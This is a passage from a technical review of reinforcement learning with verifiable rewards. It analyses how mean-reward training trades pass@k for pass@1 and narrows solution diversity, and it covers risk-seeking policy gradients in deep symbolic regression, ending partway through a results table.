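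An agent that uses tools can run a search, read the result and search again, so measuring its performance requires accounting for the number of steps allowed as well as the number of attempts. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may include up to T rounds of tool use. Training could raise it by teaching the agent to follow up on what it finds, a gain that more attempts from the base model would not easily match. Yue and colleagues suggest training with many rounds of interaction as a way past the base model's limits. As with the token limit, a comparison at one small T may mostly show which model works in fewer steps. Yang lists crossovers in tool use as an open question, which the maths results do not answer.

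All of these before-and-after comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used models with 7 billion or fewer. They describe what particular training runs did to particular models, and don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. A base model's pass@256 also counts only the problems it solved within 256 tries.

### Variety lost on problems the model still solves

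Measuring lost variety requires a rule for when two correct solutions differ. Counting different wordings doesn't work, because a model can phrase the same method in many ways. Researchers therefore use tasks where a program can identify which solution the model gave.

Zhou and Li used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A solver lists every solution, counting those that differ only in order as one. Solution coverage is the share of that list that the model finds in 320 samples.

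The paper reports results for a 3B Qwen model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Between steps 50 and 275, coverage fell by 67%, from 0.337 to 0.111, while pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. The paper's text describes that rise as more than fiftyfold, but these figures give a 5.6-fold increase. The fiftyfold claim fits only if the comparison starts at step 25, and coverage fell by 41% from that step. The untrained base model had a coverage of only 0.097 because it rarely produced a valid answer. Training therefore widened the range of solutions before narrowing it, and the final model's range is narrower than at step 50 but no narrower than the base model's.

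Part of that fall comes from problems the model no longer solved, since pass@256 also dropped, from 59.6% to 38.5%. To exclude these, Zhou and Li looked only at the 58 problems that the model solved at both checkpoints. Coverage on those fell from 0.564 to 0.286. In a public GRPO run on the same puzzle, overall coverage also fell, by 43%, while pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

Much of the lost variety is still in the model. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and supplied that opening to the PPO model. It then completed a solution from the chosen group 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8% without the opening. For 28 openings that the late model never chose in 320 free samples, it completed a solution 53% of the time when given the opening. On Yang's locked prompts, by contrast, thousands of correct tokens rarely helped. Countdown solutions are short,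 though, and a long proof leaves more room for error after a good start.

The same loss appears in ordinary word problems. In one from the grade-school benchmark, a baker ends up with 110 cookies after several changes, and the task is to find how many the baker made the year before. The 7B Qwen base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After direct RLVR, the model never worked backwards in 64 samples and mostly set up the same equation. OLMo-3 still worked backwards in 6 of 64 samples after its staged training. Pass@64 was 100% for all three models.

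A raw count of distinct correct solutions can mislead, because a more accurate model has more chances to show variety. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose a measure that removes the effect of accuracy. Let q be the share of correct samples that use a given solution. Then

diversity = 1 − Σ q²

where the sum runs over all the solutions. This is the probability that two correct samples, drawn at random, use different solutions. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and spreads its successes evenly over four solutions. Eight samples will contain 0.73 distinct solutions on average, and the diversity is 0.75. After training it is right 90% of the time but uses one solution in 85% of its successes and each of the others in 5%. Eight samples now contain 1.92 distinct solutions, which looks like progress, while the diversity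 has fallen to 0.27.

d'Aliberti and colleagues applied this measure to ModeBench, their set of five kinds of task with many valid answers, including graph colouring, Python programs and meal planning. They trained a 3B Qwen model with three algorithms and five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. In the Python task, the model had solved 73 of 128 held-out prompts in more than one way, and after one of the algorithms it did so for only 22. One of the three was MaxRL, which combines objectives for different numbers of samples, so giving weight to repeated sampling did not by itself keep the solutions varied.

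The strongest commercial models also produce few distinct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found between one and four of the several hundred solutions that exist. Nobody outside the company can compare it with its base model, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning caused the lack of variety.

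Whether lost variety is a problem depends on the use. When the task is a proof that Lean can check, one proof is enough. Variety is useful when users want a choice or when the requirements change. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested changing requirements by collecting eight answers, then removing an ingredient or a colour from the task. Models that had practised every known solution equally were more likely to have a valid answer left. These models trained repeatedly on a replay buffer containing one verified example of each solution, which raised accuracy as well as diversity. Replay works alongside the usual reward objective and does not require a risk-seeking one.

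### A measuring procedure

Yang's recommendations and the checks above combine into a procedure that a developer can run before choosing an objective:

1. Fix the largest number of samples that users will draw, and take at least that many from both models on the same prompts. Do not extrapolate from fewer. Include several checkpoints from the training run, because the best one may not be the last.

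2. Set a generous token limit and record how many answers each model fails to finish. If a higher limit changes the comparison, the limit was too low. For agents, do the same with the number of tool calls.

3. Spend the remaining budget on more prompts, and keep them separate from the training data. The variance of the average difference is (differences between prompts + sampling noise within prompts) / number of prompts, and extra samples per prompt reduce only the noise term. In one of Yang's simulations, about a million answers spread over 4,000 prompts detected a loss 88% of the time. The same number spread over 1,000 prompts detected it 49% of the time.

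4. Compute the paired difference at every k and draw a simultaneous confidence band. Call a crossover established only if the band is above zero at a smaller k and below zero at a larger one. If the band includes zero at the k that users need, the result is undecided.

5. List the prompts that only one of the two models solved, and sample them again. Prompts that stay at zero for the trained model are better candidates for real losses than those that recover. Read some of the answers, both for repeated mistakes and for correct results that rest on bad reasoning.

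6. On prompts that both models solve, have a program identify the distinct correct solutions, and compute the chance that two correct samples differ. Where no program can do this, the first calculation in each answer is a rough substitute.

7. Match the remedy to the loss. A certified loss at the k that users need is a reason to try training on pass@k. If the model has lost only variety, pass@k training gives no direct reward for restoring it, and a method that tracks distinct solutions is the better candidate.

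## Why training on average reward can narrow solutions

Mean-reward training raises the probability of correct answers, yet it can also make a model use fewer methods or stop solving a prompt it could once solve. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. First, a verifier rewards all correct solutions equally, so the objective does nothing to preserve less common ones. Second, a training step can reward only the solutions that the policy sampled. Third, all prompts share one set of weights, so a change that improves results on most prompts can worsen them on the rest.

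### Equal rewards for every correct solution

Average reward, like pass@k, does not measure variety among correct solutions. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the objective, however it divides that probability among them.

The training steps themselves are not neutral. Suppose a policy gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, and GRPO draws eight samples. On average the batch contains 2.4 copies of the first solution and 0.8 of the second. Every correct sample has the same advantage, so the more common solution gets three times the total push. For two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, Lochab and colleagues derive

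expected change in log(π₁/π₂) = η · A · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size, A the advantage of a correct sample and K the number of samples. The leading solution pulls further ahead, and it does so faster as the gap widens. A tie doesn't last either, because a random batch will contain more copies of one solution than of the other. In a simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on whichever output started ahead, and on an arbitrary one when all three started level. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds a similar bias: correct answers that the base model already favours are more likely to gain probability, and they gain more of it.

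This feedback comes from the update rule, not the reward. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. This update raises accuracy without changing the proportions among the correct answers.

The mechanism accounts well for lost variety, such as when a model stopped solving the baker problem backwards. But moving probability from one correct answer to another leaves a prompt's pass@k unchanged, so the mechanism does not explain why pass@k falls, although Lochab and colleagues offer it as the reason. Their remedy, which penalizes uneven use of the correct solutions, did raise pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 points (three problems out of 30). Variety on one prompt can help the model solve others only if the prompts are connected in some way.

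### Rare solutions that no sample hits

If a correct solution has probability ε, the chance that k samples all miss it is

(1 − ε)^k

A solution with probability 0.01 is absent from a set of eight samples 92% of the time. If that probability doesn't change over five visits to the prompt, there is a 67% chance that the solution appears in none of the 40 samples.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, builds an argument on this formula. Let a prompt have two separate families of correct solutions, or modes, one that the policy has discovered and another with probability below ε. The chance that k samples include the undiscovered mode is at most about kε. When they miss it, the update raises the probability of the discovered mode, which makes the next miss more likely. Eventually the discovered mode has probability 1 − δ, for some small δ, and the advantage of k samples over one is only

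pass@k − pass@1 = δ − δ^k

which shrinks to nothing along with δ. Yu concludes that pass@k is a good diagnostic but a poor training objective, since extra weight on a success is useless when the batch contains no success.

The middle step needs a repair before it applies to GRPO. Yu assumes that every sample in the batch belongs to the discovered mode and that the update has no baseline. Under GRPO, a batch of nothing but correct samples has zero advantage throughout and changes nothing. The common solution gains only when the batch contains both correct and wrong samples. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often N samples include both kinds and still miss the rare solution:

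(1 − ε)^N − (p − ε)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution, and the other two remove the batches that are all correct or all wrong. The resulting probability rises and then falls as N grows, because very small batches are often all correct or all wrong, while very large ones usually include the rare solution.

A batch of this kind can lower the rare solution's probability without penalising it, because a model's probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a common correct solution has probability 0.60, a rare correct one 0.02 and a wrong answer 0.38. Each probability is proportional to e raised to an internal score that the model computes. If the update raises the common solution's score by 0.5 and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.80 for the common solution, 0.016 for the rare one and 0.19 for the wrong answer. Accuracy rises from 0.62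 to 0.81, but the rare solution loses about a fifth of its probability.

Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on maths with five batch sizes. The second column below shows the result of their formula for an invented prompt with p = 0.5 and ε = 0.02. The other columns show their measurements. The base model scored 10.9% at pass@1 and 70.5% at pass@256.

| Samples per prompt (N) | Chance of a mixed batch that misses | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
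|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Pass@256 was lowest when training with eight samples, a common setting. Correct answers that the base model rarely gave also lost the most probability at that setting. The agreement with the formula is suggestive at best, since real prompts have many different values of p and ε and the formula can't predict which number of samples should produce the dip. Still, training with two samples instead of eight lowered pass@1 by only about one point and raised pass@256 by eleven.

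This account is also incomplete. If the rare solution is the prompt's only correct one, a batch that misses it is all wrong, every advantage is zero, and the prompt's own samples neither raise nor lower the solution's probability. Plyusov and colleagues tested this with mazes that each had exactly one accepted route. Pass@k still fell during training, although no other accepted route could have crowded out the right one. The drop must have come from training on other mazes.

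### Strategies shared between prompts

Suppose a policy has two strategies. Strategy A solves 80% of prompts and never the others. Strategy B solves only the other 20%. The policy cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so it uses A with the same probability w everywhere. Then

pass@1 = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)

pass@k = 0.8[1 − (1 − w)^k] + 0.2[1 − w^k]

| Mix of A and B | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@8 |
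|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| 99/1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Moving from an even mix to 99/1 raises pass@1 by 29 points and lowers pass@8 by 18. The even mix does better with three or more samples. B's prompts, which are a fifth of the problems, now have a success probability of 0.01 per sample, so the policy has nearly stopped solving them.

Mean-reward training shifts probability from B to A because, at any mix, each unit shifted gains 0.8 and loses 0.2. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent this. With large groups, it gives the two kinds of prompt equal weight at every mix, so the push toward A is still four times as strong as the push toward B. Near 99/1, the sampling problem also contributes, since 92% of eight-sample batches on B's prompts contain no use of B. Training on pass@8 would settle at about 55/45, where pass@1 is 0.53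 and pass@8 is 0.997.

### When a crossover is forced

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, generalises this picture to any fixed number of strategies. The policy picks strategy j with probability w_j, the same for every prompt, and strategy j solves prompt x with a fixed probability. Let f_j be the strategy's average success over all prompts, which Liu calls its fitness. After training for a time τ, the probabilities are

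w_j(τ) ∝ w_j(0) · e^(τ f_j)

Liu calls this an exponential tilt. In the example, the odds of A over B grow as e^(0.6τ) and reach 99 to 1 at τ ≈ 7.7. The formula is exact for natural policy gradient with no sampling noise, which is an idealised algorithm. GRPO stayed very close to the formula in Liu's simulations.

The main theorem assumes exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of prompts. The strategies' probabilities sum to one, so raising one lowers at least one other. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the success probability of the prompts that only a strategy whose probability fell can solve.

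It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best on some prompt. In Liu's counterexample, two specialists each score 1 on their own prompt. A generalist scores 0.96 on both of those prompts and 1 on a third, where the specialists score 0.5. Moving probability from both specialists to the generalist, in the right proportion, raises average success without lowering it on any prompt. It is enough, though, to assume that each strategy has some prompts on which its rivals almost always fail, which is a weaker assumption than exclusivity.

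Training can lower the success rate on some prompt without making the pass@k curves cross, because pass@k at very large k depends on the hardest prompts. Liu therefore adds an assumption called fine coverage, that only strategies of below-average fitness can solve the prompts where the base model's success is lowest. Training makes all of those strategies less likely, so the lowest success probability falls and the base model leads at every sufficiently large k. The two-strategy example meets this condition from a 60/40 start, because B's prompts are the hardest, with a success probability of 0.4, and B's fitness of 0.2 is below the average of 0.56.

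Without fine coverage, a fitter strategy may also cover the hardest prompts, so the curves need not cross. Liu's main text reports no crossovers in 400 simulated runs of this case, but the appendix reports crossovers in 15%. Another theorem shows that the curves cross at most once if training keeps the prompts in the same order of difficulty.

Liu also quantifies the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k by maximising pass@1 while every prompt keeps at least a fraction γ of its base success. In the two-strategy example, starting from a 50/50 split, this gives pass@1 = 0.8 − 0.3γ. At γ = 1, pass@1 does not improve, consistent with the theorem. Setting γ = 0.5 raises pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.65, half of the possible gain, and lowers pass@8 by less than two points, to 0.98.

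The most informative result about the cause is Liu's lemma "Sharing is necessary", which assumes that each prompt has its own independent policy and that training follows the full gradient flow, meaning continuous training on exact expected gradients instead of samples. Under these assumptions, each prompt's success probability rises at a rate proportional to the variance of its reward. Variance is never negative, so neither the success probability nor pass@k at any k can fall. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their idealised reweighting. A real drop in a prompt's success probability must therefore come from shared weights or sampling error. Despite the lemma's title, Liu concedes that small GRPO groups can temporarily break the guarantee.

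### Whether reinforcement learning can widen the frontier

Liu concludes much more broadly that reinforcement learning cannot widen the reasoning frontier and can only move along it. This holds in the model because the model leaves out the ways the frontier could widen. The set of strategies and their success rates are fixed, so training cannot create a strategy or improve how well one is executed. The policy also picks strategies without regard to the prompt, so it cannot learn which prompts need B.

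Relaxing the last restriction alone reverses the result. If the policy learned to use the right strategy 90% of the time on each kind of prompt, pass@1 would be 0.90 and pass@8 almost exactly 1, both higher than with the 50/50 mix. A language model's output depends on its prompt, so it can presumably learn to do this to some extent. Liu acknowledges exceptions within the fixed set of strategies, such as when one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every prompt, but these don't cover learning a new strategy or learning when to use an old one.

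Wu and colleagues found tasks where training helped at every sample count they tried. On a 20-vertex graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 88% of the puzzles in one attempt and all of them within eight. Its base model solved none in one attempt and 90% within 4,096. One explanation they suggest is that the base model can carry out the individual steps but rarely combines them, and that training with reward makes it do so reliably. In Liu's terms, that would be a new strategy. This remains uncertain, because the base model's curve was still rising at 4,096 samples and might have caught up.

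Contrary results can always be explained away in that way, which makes the main claim hard to test. A crossover at "sufficiently large" k can lie beyond any measured k. Liu names one result that would refute the theory, a pass@1 gain with no loss on any prompt under verified specialisation. But nobody has a way to list a language model's strategies and verify that they are exclusive.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues instead that training does expand what a model can solve, but that training for too long hides the gain. Once one of eight samples for a prompt is correct, the prompt's estimated pass@256 is already close to 1, so further updates on it can sharpen the policy but hardly expand what the model can solve. Most updates in standard training are of this kind. Wu and colleagues' results partly fit this account. They trained a 1.5B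 model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tracked 675 olympiad problems at 256 samples each. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of problems lost relative to the starting model rose from 22 to 61, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. But losses already outnumbered gains at step 30, so on these problems there was no early net gain for overtraining to hide.

### The invisible leash

In the original version of their paper, from July 2025, Wu and colleagues gave a different reason why training might fail to extend what a model can solve. A policy learns only from its own samples, so if the base model gives a correct solution zero probability, no sample will contain it and no reward can reinforce it. They stated this as a theorem and called the constraint an "invisible leash".

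Taken literally, the theorem almost never applies, because a language model gives every possible output a probability above zero. The paper acknowledges this and uses a practical version, in which solutions with a probability below a small threshold are out of reach because training will almost never sample them. This is the same sampling problem as before, and it explains why training seldom makes a new prompt solvable, but not why a solvable prompt stops being so. The paper's original version also claimed that every RLVR update makes a policy's outputs less varied, but the revised version contains a counterexample. If a wrong answer has probability 0.9 and the right one 0.1, moving to an even split raises both accuracy and variety.

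Wu and colleagues' revised paper retains mainly a measurement. They compared ProRL's second release with its base model on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 samples each. ProRL lost 175 questions that the base model had solved and gained 48. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The larger models they tested changed less, and a 14B model lost 23 questions and gained 8. When asked to count animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt, 30% in two and still 30% in 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% in one attempt to 40% in 1,024. ProRL apparently responded to each question the same way every time, as the 99/1 policy nearly does.

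If training on average reward keeps a model close to the solutions it already produces, one remedy is to bring in solutions from elsewhere. The original version of Wu and colleagues' paper suggests explicit exploration, or mixing in data that puts probability on solutions the model rarely produces. Their comparison of two ways to train one 7B model on the same dataset gives this some support. Supervised fine-tuning kept or raised pass@256 on all six maths benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.1% to 66.9%).

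### Anchoring the boundary prompts

Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, considers how training can lose solutions that the base model already has. Zhou sorts prompts by the base model's success probability and predicts that the losses will fall on "boundary" prompts, which the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Easier prompts yield enough correct samples for training to preserve their solutions, and on harder prompts the base model has few correct solutions to lose. On a boundary prompt, most batches are all wrong and give no signal, while updates from other prompts keep changing the shared weights. The correct solution can disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to keep it.

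Zhou trained a 7B Qwen model with GRPO in three runs and tested each trained model on 3,000 prompts sorted into categories. On the boundary prompts, pass@256 fell by 39 points, and the trained models failed an average of 654 prompts that the base model had solved. The size of this loss is doubtful because an appendix table lists only 201 lost prompts across all categories.

The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, draws eight samples from the base model for each training prompt. If at least one is correct, the model trains on that prompt with ordinary GRPO. If none is, training on that prompt uses no reward and only penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The test is crude because even when the base model solves a prompt one time in twenty, all eight samples will be wrong about two times in three. About 70% of the prompts received only the penalty.

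| Omni-MATH test set | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 | 73.0 |

Anchoring beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@256 in all three runs. GRPO scored below the base model at 256 samples, but the gap was about the size of the variation between runs, so the evidence that anchoring helps is stronger than the evidence for the crossover it was meant to fix. In single runs, leaving the protected prompts out of training reached 26.7% pass@1 and 70.5% pass@256, so the penalty seems to do more than skip hard prompts. A uniform penalty on every prompt raised pass@256 to 70.3% but cut pass@1 to 23.8%.

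Anchoring has to start early because the penalty measures drift on the current policy's samples, so it can't act on a solution that no longer appears in them. It also can't supply a solution that the base model never had. Anchoring therefore suits prompts that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. Prompts that neither model solves need outside solutions or a search that finds them.

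## Training on only the top fraction of samples

Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a set of data points, as Kepler did by hand with Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so a program has to propose and score many of them. Petersen and colleagues were working on symbolic regression when they encountered the "expectation problem" and developed their risk-seeking policy gradient.

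Deep symbolic regression uses a small recurrent neural network, which writes a sequence symbol by symbol, as its policy. The network writes the outermost operation of a formula first, so sin(cx)/log(y) becomes ÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y. Fixed rules block unhelpful combinations, such as a cosine inside a sine, by setting the probability of the disallowed symbol to zero. The network starts from scratch on each dataset, which amounts to training on a single prompt, and is not needed after the search.

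### The objective and its gradient

Let ε be a small fraction, such as 0.05, and let q be the (1 − ε)-quantile of the policy's rewards, the score that only the best ε of its samples reach. Petersen and colleagues maximise the mean reward of those samples:

J(θ) = E[R(y) | R(y) ≥ q]

The vertical bar means "given that", so samples below q do not count. The gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[(R(y) − q) ∇ log π(y) | R(y) ≥ q]

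and a batch of N samples gives the estimate

(1/εN) Σ (R(yᵢ) − q) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the samples that score at least q, and q is now the quantile of the batch.

This has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline, except that the baseline must be q. The share of samples above the threshold must stay at ε, so the threshold moves as the policy changes. Making one top sample more likely pushes an equal amount of probability out of the top fraction. The samples pushed out are at the threshold and have a reward of q, so the net gain is R(y) − q. Using a different baseline would give the gradient of a different objective, which doesn't happen in ordinary training.

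*A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) trains on the top 5% of formulas but subtracts their mean reward instead of the threshold. Formulas in the top 5% that score below this mean then have negative weights and become less likely. In expectation, this update raises the mean reward of the samples above a fixed score but gives no incentive to get more samples above that score.

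Petersen and colleagues adapted their proof from work on risk-averse objectives. In 2014, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived the policy gradient for conditional value at risk, which is the mean of the worst fraction ε of outcomes. A policy that maximises it is risk-averse because it guards against catastrophes and ignores how good the good outcomes are. Reversing the inequality that selects the worst outcomes, so that it selects the best, gives the risk-seeking objective.

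Suppose a batch of ten samples has rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and ε is 0.2. The threshold for the top fraction is 0.8, and the mean reward is 0.55. The three methods give these weights, before any overall scaling:

| Reward | Ordinary, mean baseline | Top 20% | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.45 | none | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.35 | none | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.25 to +0.15 | none | none |
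| 0.8 | +0.25 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.1 | none |
| 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.2 | none |

Ordinary training pushes the five worst samples down and the other five up, with 36% of the upward push going to the best sample. Risk-seeking training gives the best sample two thirds of the upward push. It never pushes poor samples down directly, but they still lose probability as the good ones gain it. Training on the worst fraction pushes failures down without directly pushing any sample up.

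### The algorithm

Deep symbolic regression repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget of formulas:

1. Sample a batch of formulas from the network. Petersen and colleagues used 1,000.
2. If a formula contains unknown constants, fit them to the data with a standard numerical optimiser.
3. Score every formula.
4. Set the threshold q at the (1 − ε)-quantile of the scores.
5. Discard the formulas below q.
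6. Multiply each remaining formula's gradient, ∇ log π(y), by its score minus q, and average the results.
7. Compute the gradient of an entropy bonus on the same formulas.
8. Add the two gradients and update the network.
9. If the best formula in the batch beats the best one so far, save it.

At the end the program returns the saved formula. A network whose average formula has become worse can therefore still produce a better result.

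Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible next symbols. The entropy bonus rewards a more even spread, so the network keeps sampling alternatives to the formulas that currently score best. Its coefficient is small (0.005), but the method needs some incentive to explore because the rest of the update only reinforces formulas that already score well.

### Results on the Nguyen benchmarks

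Petersen and colleagues tested the method on the 12 Nguyen benchmarks, a standard set of formulas that a program must recover from a few sample points. They ran each method 100 times per formula with different random seeds, allowing it to try up to 2 million formulas per run. A run counted as a success only if its final formula was exactly equivalent to the true one.

Two of the comparison methods used the same network and rules but a different training objective. One was the standard policy gradient. The other was priority-queue training, which stores the k best formulas found at any point in the run and raises their average log-probability:

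J(θ) = (1/k) Σ log π(yᵢ)

The sum runs over the stored formulas, all with equal weight, and k was 10. The researchers tuned each of the three methods separately over 81 combinations of settings. They also ran Eureqa, a commercial program. The table gives the share of successful runs, in percent, for five of the benchmarks and the average over all 12:

| Formula | Risk-seeking | Priority queue | Standard | Eureqa |
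|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x (Nguyen-4) | 100 | 93 | 1 | 70 |
| sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 (Nguyen-5) | 72 | 73 | 5 | 73 |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) (Nguyen-7) | 35 | 41 | 3 | 85 |
| √x (Nguyen-8) | 96 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y (Nguyen-12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 46.7 | 73.9 |

The advantage of risk-seeking training over the standard policy gradient is large and appears on most of the formulas that are difficult for the standard method. Its lead over priority-queue training is much less general, since about three quarters of it comes from √x alone. The priority queue did slightly better on Nguyen-5 and Nguyen-7, by margins that chance could explain. Eureqa also did better on Nguyen-7, by a margin far too large to be chance. No method recovered Nguyen-12. On four harder variants, risk-seeking training averaged 59.0%, priority-queue training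 40.5% and the standard gradient 0.2%. Again, most of the lead over the priority queue comes from one formula, sin(x²)cos(x) − 2.

The symbol set has no square root, so to express one the network has to write something like exp(x/(x + x) · log(x)). At the end of training on this problem, the standard policy gradient had the higher mean reward over the whole batch, but risk-seeking training had the higher mean reward over its top 5% of samples, and its best formula was also better. The standard method's top 5% had stopped improving early on. Risk-seeking training is meant to improve the best samples, even if the average is lower.

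In a separate test on Nguyen-4 with random noise added to the rewards, risk-seeking training still recovered the formula reliably at high noise levels, whereas the priority queue's success came to depend on luck. The queue keeps a formula with an inflated score until enough others beat that score, but the risk-seeking method draws and scores a fresh batch each time. The top 5% of a noisy batch also contains formulas with inflated scores, and the test covers only one benchmark, so it does not establish that the method tolerates reward errors in general.

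### When rewards are only right or wrong

The proof of the gradient formula assumes that rewards vary continuously. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, many samples tie, and the method behaves very differently. As before, p is the success probability on a prompt.

If p is below ε, even the best ε of samples include some failures, so the threshold is 0. Each correct sample has a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. The estimate is then the ordinary policy gradient without a baseline, divided by ε. (If the program averages over the retained samples, as in step 6 above, the division by ε disappears, because every sample reaches a threshold of 0. The direction is the same.)

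If p is above ε, the top fraction contains only correct samples and the threshold is 1. Every correct sample then has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and the training signal vanishes. Splitting ties so that the top fraction is exactly ε, the objective is

J = min(p/ε, 1)

which rises in a straight line until p reaches ε and is flat after that. With ε = 0.05, training has no reason to raise a success probability above 5%. At that level a user who draws 20 samples gets a correct one only 64% of the time, and pass@20 would still reward an improvement.

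The cutoff is less sharp with small batches. With eight samples and ε = 0.25, the gradient is nonzero only when one or two samples are correct. A prompt with p = 0.25 gives a nonzero gradient in 58% of batches, and one with p = 0.5 still does in 14%.

The threshold also has to be computed separately for each prompt. If a developer pooled the samples from many prompts and more than a fraction ε of them were correct, the threshold would be 1 and the update would be zero for every prompt, including those the model rarely solves. Deep symbolic regression avoids this problem because it works on one dataset at a time.

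Ties can stop learning even when rewards are graded. If all the selected formulas have the same score, perhaps because the network keeps producing the same one, every weight is zero and only the entropy bonus still affects training. *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients* (Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) describes "tail barriers" that zero out the gradient in this family of methods, and proposes a more robust version of the update.

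### Choosing the fraction

Petersen and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for ε, and 0.05 worked best. That was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have done better. *SymMaP* (2025), which searches for formulas that set a parameter in programs for solving large linear systems, also typically uses 0.05. *Vertical Symbolic Regression via Deep Policy Gradient* (2024) uses 0.02 with batches of 1,024, which leaves about 20 formulas per update.

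The fraction ε that corresponds to taking the best of k samples depends on the reward distribution. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top 5% average 0.975, which is also the expected best of 39 samples. The choice of ε can also change which policy scores higher, as with the earlier policies A and B. With ε = 0.1, B's top fraction averages 1, so B scores higher than A, whose reward is always 0.6. With ε = 0.2, half of B's top fraction are failures, so its average is 0.5 and A scores higher.

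The mixture that sometimes plays A's safe answer has the highest expected best of 20 among the three. But with ε = 0.1, the mixture scores only 0.96 on the top-fraction objective, while B scores 1. A safe answer that would help only when every gamble fails adds little to the top-fraction mean. max@k is therefore a better objective for a developer who knows how many samples users will draw, because it directly measures the best of that many samples.

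A small ε also means that few samples contribute to each update. With 2 million formulas in batches of 1,000 and ε = 0.05, only about 100,000 formulas contribute to the gradient, and the other 1.9 million serve only to set the thresholds. This hardly matters in symbolic regression because scoring a formula takes little computation. *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding* (Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues, 2021) reports that runs with the same budget took an average of 4.4 minutes on one processor core.

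Discarding samples wastes more compute with language models, since a single answer can take thousands of tokens. Their batches are also small. With eight samples per prompt and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the highest score in the batch, so every weight is zero. The smallest fraction that gives any signal is one eighth. At that fraction, only the best sample has a positive weight, equal to the difference between its score and the second-best score.

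### Early commitment

A method that learns only from its best samples can settle on a mediocre formula because nothing better appears in its batches. In *Improving exploration in policy gradient search*, Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021) found a form of this problem they call "early commitment". In their runs, the network soon put nearly all its probability on one choice of first symbol and varied only the later ones. The first symbol is the outermost operation, so this leaves a large part of the search space unexplored.

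The standard entropy bonus does not prevent the first symbol from losing all its entropy, because the bonus is summed over every position in the formula and most of it can come from later symbols. Landajuela and colleagues multiplied the entropy at position i by γ^(i−1), with γ below 1, to give the early symbols more weight. With γ = 0.7, the tenth symbol counts for only 4% as much as the first. They also added a mild preference for formulas of moderate length, because an untrained network produced mostly formulas of the maximum length. Together, the two changes raised average recovery on the Nguyen benchmarks from 83.8% to 88.4% and cut the average number of training steps from 593 to 429.

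Mundhenk and colleagues brought in new formulas from outside the network. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, mutates and recombines them, and favours the fittest. In each round, the network's batch is the starting population, genetic programming improves it over several generations, and the network then trains on its own batch together with the best of the results. They compared this hybrid under all three training objectives on 37 problems:

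| Method | Formulas recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Deep symbolic regression alone | 45.2 |
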